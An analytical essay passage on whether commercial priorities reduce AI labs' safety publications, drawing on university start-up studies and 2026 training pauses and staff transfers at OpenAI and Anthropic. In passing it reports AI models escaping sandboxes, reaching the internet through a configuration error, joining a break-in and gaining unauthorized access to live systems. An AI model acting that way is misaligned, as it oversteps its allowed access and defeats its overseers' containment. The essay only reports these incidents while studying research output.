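Studies of university start-ups suggest that the effect of founding a company on a scientist's research depends heavily on whether the scientist keeps the university job. *Attention to Exploration* (Fini, Perkmann and Ross, 2022) used the same kind of weighting on all researchers at Imperial College London from 2001 to 2012. Those who founded a company and stayed at the university moved on to topics that were new to them, and their later research had more impact. *Commercializing Science* (Toole and Czarnitzki, 2010) tested for a "brain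 drain" from universities. According to Fini and colleagues, it found a negative effect only for life scientists who left academic employment for their venture.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Academic Research and Faculty Entrepreneurship?* (Czarnitzki and Toole, 2009) separates the two groups among biomedical researchers. Scientists who left only partly, or came back, published as much as a control group that had never commercialized anything, while those who left for good published less. None of the entrepreneurs returned to their own earlier peak, possibly only because they started their companies at a peak, as the patenters did.

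A researcher who moves from Stanford to OpenAI resembles the scientists who left for good more than the professors with patents. But frontier labs have published far more than a typical biotechnology start-up, so the researcher's publications won't necessarily fall much. The patent study's method is more useful here than its result, but it needs data on thousands of careers. It also assumes that the records contain everything that affected both a researcher's choice and their output. A lab may hire someone for unpublished work or because a friend recommended them, and publication databases wouldn't show either reason.

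### Training pauses and staff transfers in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps that look like a temporary reversal of commercialization. If putting products first reduces safety research, these steps should increase it.

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it did this because its AI agents had been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face in July and its forthcoming model Astra seemed likely to be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers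 had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on 31 August, a month after the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* places the transfer in an earlier companywide security push, so those incidents may not have prompted it.

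OpenAI's pauses don't work as natural experiments, because safety incidents helped to prompt them, and an incident gives researchers something to write about whether or not anyone pauses training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how agents escaped from isolated machines and found new routes to the internet. An analyst who counted it as safety output couldn't tell whether OpenAI produced it because the pause freed people to do the work or because the September incident made the work urgent.

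The shelved release is an example of safety research affecting commercialization, rather than the reverse. OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns, and the company then gave up a product, at least for the time being.

The pauses were also too short. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the September one lasted 11 days, or 3% of a year. Even if everyone affected had spent that time on safety papers, the increase would not be visible in a yearly count. OpenAI also kept selling the models its customers already had while it stopped training and internal use of its most advanced ones. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

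There is no unaffected lab to compare with OpenAI or Anthropic either. KTVU lists similar incidents that Meta disclosed in August and Google in September. A count of safety papers could also stay flat even if Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers did a great deal of good, because people who work on security and reliability mostly fix systems and seldom write papers.

A later transfer at Anthropic is a better candidate. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to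 January* (Mathur) reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

More than 100 people is only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but it is more than twice the roughly 40 technical safety researchers estimated for 2025. If even a quarter of those 100 or more people join alignment research, the effect on publications could be visible, probably from late 2027.

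WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The company therefore became much richer and more answerable to shareholders in the same month that it moved people to safety work. Any rise in its safety output in 2027 could come from the money, the transfer or the year's incidents, which had made the whole industry more anxious even if none of them caused this decision.

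Comparing topics within Anthropic would remove some of this, because the new money should have helped other topics as well and would largely cancel out. If Anthropic published how many people joined each safety team, an analyst could check whether papers increased most in the topics that gained the most staff. The analyst should write down the topics and the counting rule now, before any of the papers exist. The comparison would measure how additional researchers affect published safety research, and so test the claim that a lab's priorities affect that research partly through staffing. But most of these people had been training models, not building products, so a rise in papers wouldn't show what happens when a lab takes staff off its products.
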